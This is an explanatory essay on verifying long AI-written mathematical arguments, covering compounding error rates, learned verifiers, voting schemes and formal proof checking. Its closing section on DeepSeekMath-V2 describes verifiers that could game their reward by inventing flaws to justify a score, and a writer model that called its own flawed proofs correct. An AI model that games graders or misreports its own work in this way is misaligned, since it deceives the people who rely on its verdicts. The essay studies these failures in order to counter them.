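# Checking very long machine-generated scientific arguments: learned verifiers, surrogate checkers, formal proof and compounding error

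## What there is to check in a long machine-written argument

AI systems now write mathematical proofs, derivations and scientific explanations faster than specialists can read them. Some of these texts are hundreds of pages long, and others are produced by the hundred. Before anyone builds on such a text, it needs to be checked by a human expert, a second AI model, a program that tests every line against fixed logical rules, or a procedure that looks at a few places and draws a conclusion about the rest. These methods differ enormously in the time and computing power they need, and they miss different mistakes. Length makes checking harder for all of them, because any of a text's thousands of inferences could be wrong, and one mistake may be enough to invalidate the conclusion.

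On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, the manuscripts solve 63 percent of the 372 problems in full and special cases of another 27 percent. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

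The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used, according to the OpenAI announcement summarized in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for frontier mathematics. Seventeen faulty manuscripts out of 722 would be a little over 2 percent, which is a minimum because it counts only the errors found in four days.

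Nobody could have read the whole release in four days. A specialist who spent one week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need about 14 working years, and no single specialist covers everything from number theory to quantum computing. OpenAI had met the same difficulty on a small scale in February, when it tried an internal model on the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge. The company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that for arguments of this kind "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

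Part of the October release takes less effort to check because it came with code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The size of that part depends on what one counts.

- Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, puts the share of papers with *some* Lean code at around 45 percent, or about 325 papers. That includes code that leaves out the paper's main theorem.
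- Leech and colleagues give 42 percent, and they mean complete Lean certificates.
- The French news site behind Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that Lean had verified 162 of the 722 manuscripts, which is only 22 percent. Since 162 is 44 percent of 372, this may really be a count of problems.

Papers and problems are easy to mix up because OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into families, one for each problem. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, gives its Lean badge to a whole family, which can include four or more papers. The date also matters, since OpenAI promised to add code as it obtained more. None of the three withdrawn papers had any code. OpenAI had warned in the notes to the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". It also advised readers there to check a result's verification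 status before building on it, as Chen reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

### Claims, steps and the map between them

An argument is a set of claims that leads to a main conclusion, where each claim rests on premises, earlier claims or both. Proofs, derivations and scientific explanations are all arguments. A premise is something the argument uses without arguing for it, such as an assumption, a measurement or a theorem from another paper. A step is one inference from stated premises and earlier claims to one new claim. The dependency graph shows which claims rest on which, with a dot for each claim and an arrow from it to every later claim whose step uses it.

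Seven claims about odd numbers are enough to show what the map is good for. Let *n* be any odd whole number.

| Claim | Rests on | True? | Does the argument support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k* | the premise that *n* is odd | yes | yes |
| 2. *n*² = 4*k*(*k* + 1) + 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 3. *k*(*k* + 1) is even for every whole number *k* | basic arithmetic | yes | yes |
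| 4. *n*² leaves remainder 1 on division by 8 | 2 and 3 | yes | yes |
| 5. *n*² − (*n* − 2)² = 4*n* + 4 | basic algebra | no | no |
| 6. *n*² − (*n* − 2)² is a multiple of 8 | 1 and 5 | yes | no |
| 7. *n*² exceeds (*n* − 2)² by more than 4*n* | 5 | no | no |

Claim 5 contains a sign error because (*n* − 2)² was expanded as *n*² − 4*n* − 4 instead of *n*² − 4*n* + 4. The correct difference is 4*n* − 4. For *n* = 5, the squares are 25 and 9, which differ by 16, but claim 5 gives 24. The arrows from claim 5 lead only to claims 6 and 7, so the error does not affect claims 1 to 4, including claim 4, which a paper might well announce as a result in its own right.

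Claim 7 is false. Claim 6 is true, but the argument no longer supports it. It can still be proved from claim 4. If *n* is odd, so is *n* − 2, so both squares leave remainder 1 when divided by 8, and their difference is a multiple of 8. A sensible author would repair claim 6 and withdraw claim 7.

The steps to claims 6 and 7 are valid, so anyone who accepts claim 5 must accept those claims too. The example therefore has two false claims and three unsupported ones, but only one bad step, and a step-by-step checker that reports exactly one error has done its job perfectly. The dependency graph turns that report into a list of claims to stop believing, which contains the claim with the error and every claim reachable from it along the arrows. The length of the list depends on where the error is. An error in claim 1 would have reached claims 2, 4 and 6, while an error in claim 7 would have reached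 no other claims.

Some manuscripts in the October release depend on others, which is how one wrong sign removed three papers. Leech and colleagues describe a case with more at stake. Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers is the question of whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. OpenAI's 62-page negative answer depends on two other new manuscripts from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them by 10 October. A fatal error in either would leave the 62-page proof unsupported, however carefully someone had read it. A mistake can also affect papers that build on the one containing it. The release includes a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Four other papers in the release cite this proof, so it is fortunate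 that it came with Lean code.

Some parts of a long argument do not depend on each other. For example, one family of papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard certain constraint puzzles are to solve even approximately. It also contains separate, direct proofs of several hardness results that mathematicians already knew would follow from the conjecture. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, these direct proofs start from established theorems, so a gap in the proof of the conjecture would not affect them.

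### What "correct" can mean

An argument can be correct in any of four senses, and a checker that tests for one may not test for the others.

Whether each step follows is the narrowest of the four questions and the easiest to hand to a machine. It concerns only inferences, so every step can follow while the conclusion is false. A reader who takes claim 5 on trust and then checks claim 7 could be misled in this way. In the two papers that used the faulty construction, every step may likewise have followed. Whether a mistake counts as a bad step or a false premise depends on where one draws the boundary of the argument. The sign error was a bad step in the three withdrawn papers taken together, but a false premise for someone reading only one of the two dependent papers.

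Checking the steps of an argument cannot show that its premises are true. *The S-matrix conjecture* (Li, 2026) is an unusually clear example. The conjecture, which Harwit and Sloane proposed, sets a minimum size for the inverse of any invertible matrix without negative entries. Cheng had proved it when the number of rows is odd, and Frankel and Urschel had proved it for even numbers from 1,000 up. Li proved it for all even numbers and formalized the proof in Lean, taking only one mathematical result from outside, a lemma by Frankel and Urschel. Lean therefore guarantees that the even case holds if the lemma does. The odd case still rests on Cheng's paper. Li names the lemma, so a doubtful reader knows exactly where to look. Arguments in chemistry or medicine also have measurements among their premises, which no logic program can test.

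Another thing to check is whether the argument proves the result it is said to prove. The S-matrix conjecture is proved and the Lean code is correct, but announcing a Lean-checked proof of the whole conjecture would overstate what Lean checked. For 27 percent of the problems in OpenAI's release, the manuscripts settle special cases, so a reader who goes by the problem's name will overestimate what was proved. A proof assistant cannot catch these mistakes, because it checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. A person or a model has to compare that statement with the original problem. Leech and colleagues write that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release match the original problems.

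Finally, a reader may want to understand *why* the conclusion holds. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, makes the case for this in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a skeptic, who gives way only when compelled. Lean mechanizes the skeptic, and Friedman objects that a reader who receives only the certificate has never played that part. In an example Friedman takes from the mathematician David Bessis, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail, and the failure will convince them that two is the maximum.

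A certificate seems to be enough for someone who only wants to apply a theorem, since most people who use a theorem have never worked through its proof, and a certificate is a better authority than most. It is less adequate for anyone who has to repair or extend the argument. The fact that all odd squares leave the same remainder rescued claim 6 above, and a verdict of "true" or "false" on that claim would not have supplied this fact.

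### Two ways to be wrong

A checker is anything that takes an argument and accepts or rejects it, whether it is a person, a model, a program or a protocol. It can fail in two directions. A false acceptance passes an argument or a step that is invalid. A false rejection turns down one that is valid. Suppose that a checker goes through an argument of 1,000 steps, of which 20 are invalid, with these results:

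| | Invalid steps | Valid steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker rejects | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Checker accepts | 4 | 966 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

There are 4 false acceptances and 14 false rejections. Two further measures describe how useful the checker's reports are. Recall is the share of the real errors that it finds, and precision is the share of its reported errors that are real:

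recall = 16 / 20 = 80 percent

precision = 16 / 30 ≈ 53 percent

The meaning of a percentage depends on its denominator. This checker gives the right verdict on 982 of the 1,000 steps, only two more than a checker that accepted everything and found no errors. Its false acceptances make up 20 percent of the invalid steps (100 percent minus the recall) but only 0.4 percent of the accepted ones. The 20 percent describes the checker, while the 0.4 percent depends just as much on the writer, who made few mistakes.

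A checker's precision also depends on the writer, and it falls as the writer makes fewer errors. If the same checker is given a better argument, with 2 invalid steps in 1,000 instead of 20, and performs as before, it will catch 1.6 of the 2 on average and wrongly reject about 14 valid steps. Its precision will drop from 53 percent to about 10. About nine out of ten of its reports will then be false alarms, and whoever has to follow them up may stop reading them.

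### Ways to check without reading everything

A learned verifier is a language model trained or prompted to judge whether an argument or a step is correct. It reads ordinary mathematical prose and returns a verdict or a score, often with a list of suspected errors.

A surrogate checker predicts the result of a check that takes more time, labour or money, such as a laboratory experiment, a panel of experts or a long run of a proof assistant. People usually use it to sort a large pile of candidates so that only the promising ones go on to the full check.

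A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by its fixed logical rules. A small part of the program, called the kernel, makes the final check. Proof assistants cannot read prose, so a person or a model first has to formalize the argument by translating both the statement and the proof into the proof assistant's language.

Partial inspection means checking only a few places in an argument. The checker can pick them at random or have two models debate until they narrow their disagreement to a single step. Either way, the argument must be written so that a mistake anywhere is detectable in the places the checker inspects.

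## How small error rates add up over many steps

Suppose that a conclusion needs all *n* steps of an argument, and that each step has the same probability *e* of being invalid, whatever happened at the other steps. The first step is valid with probability 1 − *e*, the first two with probability (1 − *e*)², and so on:

P(all *n* steps valid) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each step independently has probability *e* of containing an error, an argument of *n* steps is free of errors with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For small *e* this is close to exp(−*ne*), where *ne* is the average number of errors per argument. If a writer makes an error in one step out of 1,000 on average, only about 37 percent of their 1,000-step arguments are free of errors, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

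| Steps | 1 error in 100 | 1 error in 1,000 | 1 error in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

If each step has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, an argument of *n* steps is flawless with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. An argument ten times as long therefore needs about a tenth of the error rate per step to be equally reliable. Yann LeCun used this formula in 2023 to argue that language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) after another, are doomed to fail at long outputs. The formula also implies that small gains in accuracy per step can allow much longer runs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates the length at which the chance of a flawless run falls to *s* as ln(*s*) / ln(1 − *e*), or about 0.69/*e* when *s* is 50 percent. A model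 that improves from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy per step gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but the length at which it has a 50 percent chance of a flawless run rises from 69 steps to 693.

The *n* in the formula counts only the steps that a conclusion depends on. In the odd-number argument above, *n* is four for claim 4 and two for claim 7.

If a checker with a recall of 90 percent is added, and the writer correctly repairs every error it reports, one error in ten survives. The error rate drops to 0.0001, and the share of correct arguments rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90 percent. If one repair in ten fails, the share is 83 percent.

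Discarding every argument with a reported error, instead of repairing it, would give the same reliability but keep only about 41 percent of the arguments. Of those, 90 percent would be correct.

### Correct arguments that fail the check

We have assumed so far that the checker raises no false alarms. If it wrongly rejects 1 percent of valid steps, a correct argument of 1,000 steps passes without a flag with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about one time in 23,000. On average, such an argument triggers ten false alarms.

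A rule that accepts an argument only if no step is flagged would therefore reject nearly every argument, correct or not. The flags are still useful for deciding where to look, since checking ten or eleven flagged steps takes less work than reading all 1,000. The false-rejection rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000 per step for 90 percent of correct 1,000-step arguments to pass without a flag.

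Real checkers do seem prone to rejecting valid proofs. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models, released from late 2024 onwards, on proofs in a bare logical notation that a program can check exactly. For one task they took 300 correct proofs, half of them longer than 71 steps, and corrupted 53. False rejections were the most common mistake at every level of ability. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 valid proofs, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12 percent of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored highest overall at 96 percent, never accepted a corrupted proof, so most of its mistakes were on valid ones.

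If GPT-5.2's false alarms came at an even rate per step, that rate would be about 0.15 percent, and the model would accept only 23 percent of correct 1,000-step proofs. This extrapolation may be too pessimistic. If every extra step added its own risk of a false alarm, one would expect accuracy to fall as proofs got longer, but among the 12 best models it hardly depended on length. However, Arkoudas and Batzoglou excluded from that comparison a family of 15 much longer proofs, some several hundred steps long, and even strong models did worse on these. Those proofs also contain very large formulas, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from length.

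### What a second and third check add

If several checks make independent mistakes, their miss rates multiply. Two checks that each miss 10 percent of errors together miss 1 percent, and three miss 0.1 percent. But some errors may be invisible to all of them, perhaps because the models behind the checks learned the same misconception from the same textbooks. Suppose that this is true of 2 percent of errors, and that each check finds 90 percent of the rest. For 1,000 steps with one error per 1,000, and with every reported error repaired, the shares of correct arguments are:

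| Number of checks | All misses independent | 2% of errors invisible to every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 98.0% |

The second check is well worth having in both columns. After the third, the right-hand column has almost stopped moving, and a hundred more checks of the same kind would add about a tenth of a percentage point. The ceiling also drops as arguments get longer: at 10,000 steps it is 82 percent. Only a check with different blind spots can raise it. (Scientific evidence has a similar weakness when many papers rely on the same data.)

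An average success rate can hide blind spots of this sort. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports how often models solve arithmetic problems within 32 attempts. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025 solved 14 percent of multiplications of six-digit numbers in base 7 at the first attempt. If it had had the same 14 percent chance on every problem at every attempt, it would have solved 99 percent of them within 32 attempts, but it solved 84 percent. Some problems were evidently much harder for this model than others, and repeated attempts helped less with those.

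False rejections multiply too, and how much they do depends on the rule for combining verdicts. Take independent checks that each miss 10 percent of invalid steps and wrongly reject 1 percent of valid ones:

| Rule for accepting a step | Correct 1,000-step arguments with no flag | Arguments correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| One check accepts | 0.004% | 90.5% |
| Three checks all accept | practically 0 | 99.9% |
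| At least two of three accept | 74% | 97.2% |
| At least three of five accept | 99% | 99.1% |

With five checks, a majority vote does well on both counts. Liu and colleagues derive how the difference between majority and unanimous voting grows with the length of the argument. To keep an argument of *n* steps reliable, the number of checks per step has to grow roughly as log *n*. If the checks must be unanimous, a valid step becomes less likely to be accepted as their number grows, and the expected computation can grow as *n* log *n* times a further power of *n*. A majority vote keeps the chance of acceptance steady, so the computation grows only as *n* log *n*. Both results assume that the checks are independent given whether the step is valid, and a blind spot violates this assumption.

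### Retrying a step until it passes

Liu and colleagues analyze a procedure that checks each step of an argument before moving to the next. A model proposes versions of a step until a checker accepts one, and the next step builds on that version. If the checker rejects *R* versions in a row, the run stops.

Let *ρ* be the probability that the checker rejects a version, and *α* the share of accepted versions that are wrong. The chance that all *n* steps finish correctly is then at least

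[(1 − *ρ*ᴿ)(1 − *α*)]ⁿ

The first factor is the chance that any version is accepted, and it rises with more retries. The second factor does not depend on *R*, so if one in every 5,000 versions a checker accepts is wrong, that rate stays the same however many versions it rejected first.

Their worked example has 100 steps, a limit of 12 attempts per step, a rejection probability of one half and an *α* of 0.0002. The formula guarantees a success rate above 95 percent. Since most steps pass within a couple of attempts, the expected total is under 200 attempts, although the limit would allow 1,200. With the same settings and 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to 64 percent. More retries can raise it, but only as far as 82 percent, because 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82. To guarantee 90 percent, *α* has to stay below about 1 in 950 for 100 steps and 1 in 9,500 for 1,000 steps. (Retrying whole arguments brings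 a further risk, because every new attempt is another chance for a wrong argument to slip through.)

These are worst-case bounds for a writer that never recovers from an accepted error, and the paper's experiments do not test them. Its best-known results are probably those for pairs of mathematics problems. Four DeepSeek-R1 models solved the second problem of a pair 36.2 percent of the time without any material from the first, 57.2 percent with the first answer in the prompt, and 58.3 percent with the reasoning as well. The 21-point gain from adding the answer is hard to interpret because the two problems in each pair were mathematically unrelated, the prompts also differed in their instructions, and a correct second answer counted even if the first was wrong. The gain does not establish that reusing earlier results works, and it is not evidence about long chains in which each step needs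 the one before.

### A million steps by voting

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and their system, MAKER, made every one correctly.

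MAKER uses a fresh call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model answers with the next move and the position that results, and this position goes into the next prompt. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to a single rival, then the right answer wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

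*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

Meyerson and colleagues report an error rate on the order of 1 in 1,000 for answers of normal length. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the run would contain about 1,050 errors on average without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35 percent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three would give a 99.9 percent chance. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting can achieve very low error rates with little extra computation when its assumptions hold.

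The Towers of Hanoi meets those assumptions unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model never had to devise one. Each step had one correct answer, which was short enough for a program to check whether two votes matched. All the steps were about equally easy, and each call needed only the current position, even after half a million moves. The researchers already knew the right answers, so they could also measure the error rate on a sample before starting the full run.

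Votes are harder to count in most proofs, because two valid next steps may have nothing in common, and two versions of the same step may differ in every word. Something has to decide which votes count as equal. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model, which would reintroduce a fallible checker. They describe MAKER as a test of carrying out a known plan and leave finding plans to future work.

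Even here, the errors were not quite independent. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step went wrong in both of two runs. But the trial was too small to detect a moderate amount of overlap: at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, if errors were independent, we would expect only 0.01 steps to go wrong in both runs. In the full run, we would expect at most one or two steps whose first two votes were both wrong. The researchers found many more when they allowed very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. They reduced the number by discarding such answers, on the theory that a rambling or misformatted answer is a sign of confusion, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

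More voting on a step makes the result worse if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the right answer will be the first to lead by three votes 23 percent of the time, and the first to lead by ten votes less than 2 percent of the time.

### Errors that follow errors

MAKER's short prompts may have had another advantage, because models can get worse when their own earlier mistakes are in the prompt. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary in which each five-letter word had a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025, which had to answer immediately. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B,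 made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on.

To test whether longer prompts alone explained this, the researchers rewrote earlier turns so that a chosen share of the previous totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect with no planted errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models handled length better, but size did not eliminate the effect of earlier errors, which the paper calls self-conditioning.

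Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which write out their reasoning before answering, were unaffected even when every previous total was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct answers more than plausible continuations. Another possible reason is that they worked out each turn from scratch, as their reasoning did not refer to the earlier answers. For the models without thinking, deleting the old turns helped, but telling them to double-check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

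Self-conditioning leaves the 37 percent figure above unchanged, because a run without errors has no earlier errors that could cause more. But it adds errors to the arguments that do go wrong. Suppose that the error rate is 1 in 1,000 until the first mistake and 1 in 100 after it. A flawed 1,000-step argument will then contain about seven errors on average instead of 1.6. If a checker with 90 percent recall goes over the finished text and the writer repairs what it finds, about 70 percent of arguments end up correct. If the checker instead goes over each step before the writer continues, the figure is 90 percent, as in the original example, because most errors are repaired before they can cause others.

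The same paper measured how many additions a thinking model could do in a single reply with at least 80 percent success. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the basic law, these lengths correspond to error rates of about 1 in 10,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 540 per step. All three models date from 2025, so these results don't show current limits. They may also slightly overstate the models' ability to carry out long reasoning, since a sum can be done in any order and its steps don't have to follow one another.

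### Hard steps and easy steps

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that all parts of a text are equally risky. They point to studies in which only about 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context or decide a model's answer. Most of the others follow from grammar and from what the text has already established, and these get easier to predict as the text grows. Their alternative to the basic law has two error rates:

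P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)ᵏ × (1 − *e*_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of key tokens. Differences in difficulty do not by themselves change the chance of a flawless argument much, because when error rates are small, that chance depends almost entirely on their sum. If 100 of 1,000 steps have an error rate of 0.9 percent and the other 900 have a rate of 0.01 percent, the average is still about 1 in 1,000, and the formula applied to steps still gives a 37 percent chance of a flawless argument.

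The objection therefore depends on the stronger hypothesis that *k* grows more slowly than the text. If the easy steps almost never fail and an argument ten times as long has only about three times as many hard steps, the chance of success falls from 40 to 6 percent, compared with about 0.01 percent under the basic law. If *k* stops growing, the risk stops growing too. Arbuzov and colleagues admit that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they based their curves on arguments from other people's evidence rather than fitting them to data.

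The hypothesis seems plausible for an essay that states a few facts and then elaborates on them. It is less convincing for a long proof, where each new lemma may require its own hard step. A wrong synonym is also harmless, but an error in any of the *n* steps matters because *n* counts only the steps that the conclusion needs.

Arbuzov and colleagues argue more convincingly against the assumption that errors are permanent. Models often correct earlier mistakes as they write, which the basic law doesn't account for. The law also gives the probability that every step is valid, which is lower than the probability that the conclusion is true. Claim 6 in the odd-number example was true even though its support was faulty, and some arguments are designed so that their conclusions hold even if a few claims are false.

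### Length and correctness in machine-written proofs

In another part of their study, Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models write proofs for 300 logic problems and used a program to count the logical errors. The counts make it possible to test whether errors fall at random. The last column of the table below shows the basic law applied to the average number of errors per proof.

| Model | Logical errors per line | Estimated logical errors | Proofs with a logical error | Number expected if errors fell at random |
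|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0401 | 737 | 160 | 274 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0324 | 1,659 | 91 | 299 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0252 | 1,046 | 61 | 291 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0092 | 138 | 58 | 111 |

GPT-5, the oldest of these models, came out in August 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in early 2026. In all four cases, the errors are concentrated in far fewer proofs than the law predicts. Claude Opus 4.5 made about 18 errors in each of its faulty proofs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 17. This must be partly because some proofs are longer than others and some problems are much harder. Earlier errors may also have led to later ones in the same proof, but the causes can't be separated using these counts alone. Whatever the causes, putting the average error rate into (1 − *e*)ⁿ would have badly underestimated how many proofs were free of logical errors.

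Correct proofs tended to be shorter, though not for every model. On problems about faulty circuits, the median length of all proofs was about 1.5 times that of the correct ones, averaged over the models. The ratio was above 2 for Grok 3, Llama 3.1 405B and o3-mini, but close to 1 for GPT-5.2. The researchers think that weaker models ramble when they cannot find a proof. If so, the extra length is a result of failure, and asking for shorter proofs would not make them more correct.

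A task in which models filled gaps in existing proofs gave even less support to a simple effect of length. The correlation between the length of the original proof and success was −0.15 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-5.4 and 0.09 for GPT-5.2. But in a minimal proof system with a single rule of inference, accuracy fell quickly as the problems got bigger. The difficulty of each step seems to matter at least as much as the number of steps.

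The effect of length also changes from one generation of models to the next. *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of deductive arguments, compares accuracy on arguments with different numbers of inferences. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, falls steeply as the arguments grow, while that of the much newer GPT-5.5 stays almost flat. The arguments have at most seven inferences, so this result does not rule out an error rate that would be serious over 1,000 steps. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 per step would lower accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points over seven steps.

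Many of the errors that Arkoudas and Batzoglou found were surprisingly basic. In one proof, GPT-5.2 concluded that a statement was true because either it or another statement was true. The researchers took one bad step from each faulty proof by nine leading models and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. All nine models recognized every one of their own errors, and on average rated them as easy to spot. A model evidently doesn't repeat all its mistakes when it checks its own work, at least when it sees the step on its own. But every step in this test was invalid, so the test didn't measure how many valid steps the same models would have rejected.

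## Language models trained to judge proofs

The nine models recognized their own bad steps after researchers had picked those steps out of the proofs, but a learned verifier has to find the bad steps itself. Its input is the problem, the argument and instructions on what counts as an error, and its output depends on the type of verifier. An outcome verifier gives one verdict on the whole argument, sometimes after looking only at the final answer. A step-level verifier, also called a process reward model, labels each step as valid or invalid. A critique-writing verifier lists the errors it finds, explains them and gives the argument a score.

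*TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical computer science, gives each proof a single verdict. Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, receives the problem, the candidate proof and a correct reference proof, and judges the candidate four times. The proof passes if at least three judgements are favourable. The reference proof presumably makes checking much easier, but nobody has one for an open problem.

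### A right answer from a wrong proof

What is the largest whole number that divides *n*² − 1 for every odd number *n*? A model might answer like this:

1. *n*² − 1 = (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1).
2. Since *n* is odd, both factors are even.
3. A product of two even numbers is a multiple of 8, so 8 always divides *n*² − 1.
4. For *n* = 3, *n*² − 1 is 8, so no larger number always works. The answer is 8.

The answer is correct, but step 3 is wrong because 2 × 6 = 12 is a product of two even numbers and not a multiple of 8. A verifier that compares the final answer with an answer key will accept the argument. A step-level verifier should reject step 3 and accept the rest. A critique-writing verifier should also explain the error, and it might suggest repairing the step by noting that *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4. The mistake matters because the same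 false rule would "prove" that (*n* − 1)(*n* + 3) is always a multiple of 8, although it equals 12 when *n* = 3.

*PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected model responses to 2,500 science and engineering problems, and experts found that 17 percent of the responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. It then tested verifiers on 2,530 responses that the open model GPT-OSS-120B had judged inconsistently. Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning judged the final answer correctly 90 percent of the time, but the response as a whole only 79 percent of the time. For GPT-5 with extended reasoning, the figures were 90 and 88 percent.

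A verifier can reach the correct verdict on a whole proof for the wrong reason. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the errors in 888 machine-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. They scored each verifier twice, once on its verdict alone and once on whether its explanation also matched the experts' analysis.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
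|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 79% | 73% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 35% |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62 percent of the invalid proofs. On the logic proofs in the previous section, false rejections were more common than false acceptances. The difference may be because proofs in ordinary prose always leave something out, and a lenient reader may assume that a gap is harmless. Kong and colleagues also kept only proofs on which a verifier had wavered, so their error rates are for hard cases.

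Their experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which need only a small correction. The two can be hard to tell apart. Step 3 above, for example, makes the proof fail as written, but adding one sentence repairs it.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to find flaws

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a proof writer together with a verifier that writes critiques (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). The company began with 17,503 competition problems and had an existing model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap.

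The verifier reads a problem, a proof and this rubric, describes any flaws, and predicts a score *s*′. If the mathematicians' score is *s*, the verifier earns

*R*_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

provided that its output has the required format. Training makes high-earning outputs more likely. If the mathematicians had given the odd-number proof 0.5, the verifier would earn 1 for predicting 0.5, and 0.5 for predicting either 0 or 1.

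A verifier can earn this reward in full by predicting the right score and inventing a flaw to justify it. For example, it would get full marks for giving the odd-number proof 0.5 and falsely claiming that step 2 was wrong. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians graded critiques to provide its training examples. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that inventing a flaw lowers the reward if the meta-verifier detects it.

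The meta-verifier's average grade for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the training had rewarded the verifier for getting high grades from the meta-verifier, so some of the gain may come from critiques that get higher grades without being more accurate.

The writer's main reward is the verifier's score for its proof. At first, when the writer had to produce a proof and judge it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. So DeepSeek made it add a critique of its own proof, and rewarded it with

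*R* = 0.76 × (verifier's score) + 0.24 × *R*_score × (grade of the self-critique)

Here *R*_score compares the writer's score for its own proof with the verifier's. If the self-critique gets full marks, the formula gives:

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure pays better than hiding it, and a correct proof pays much better than either.

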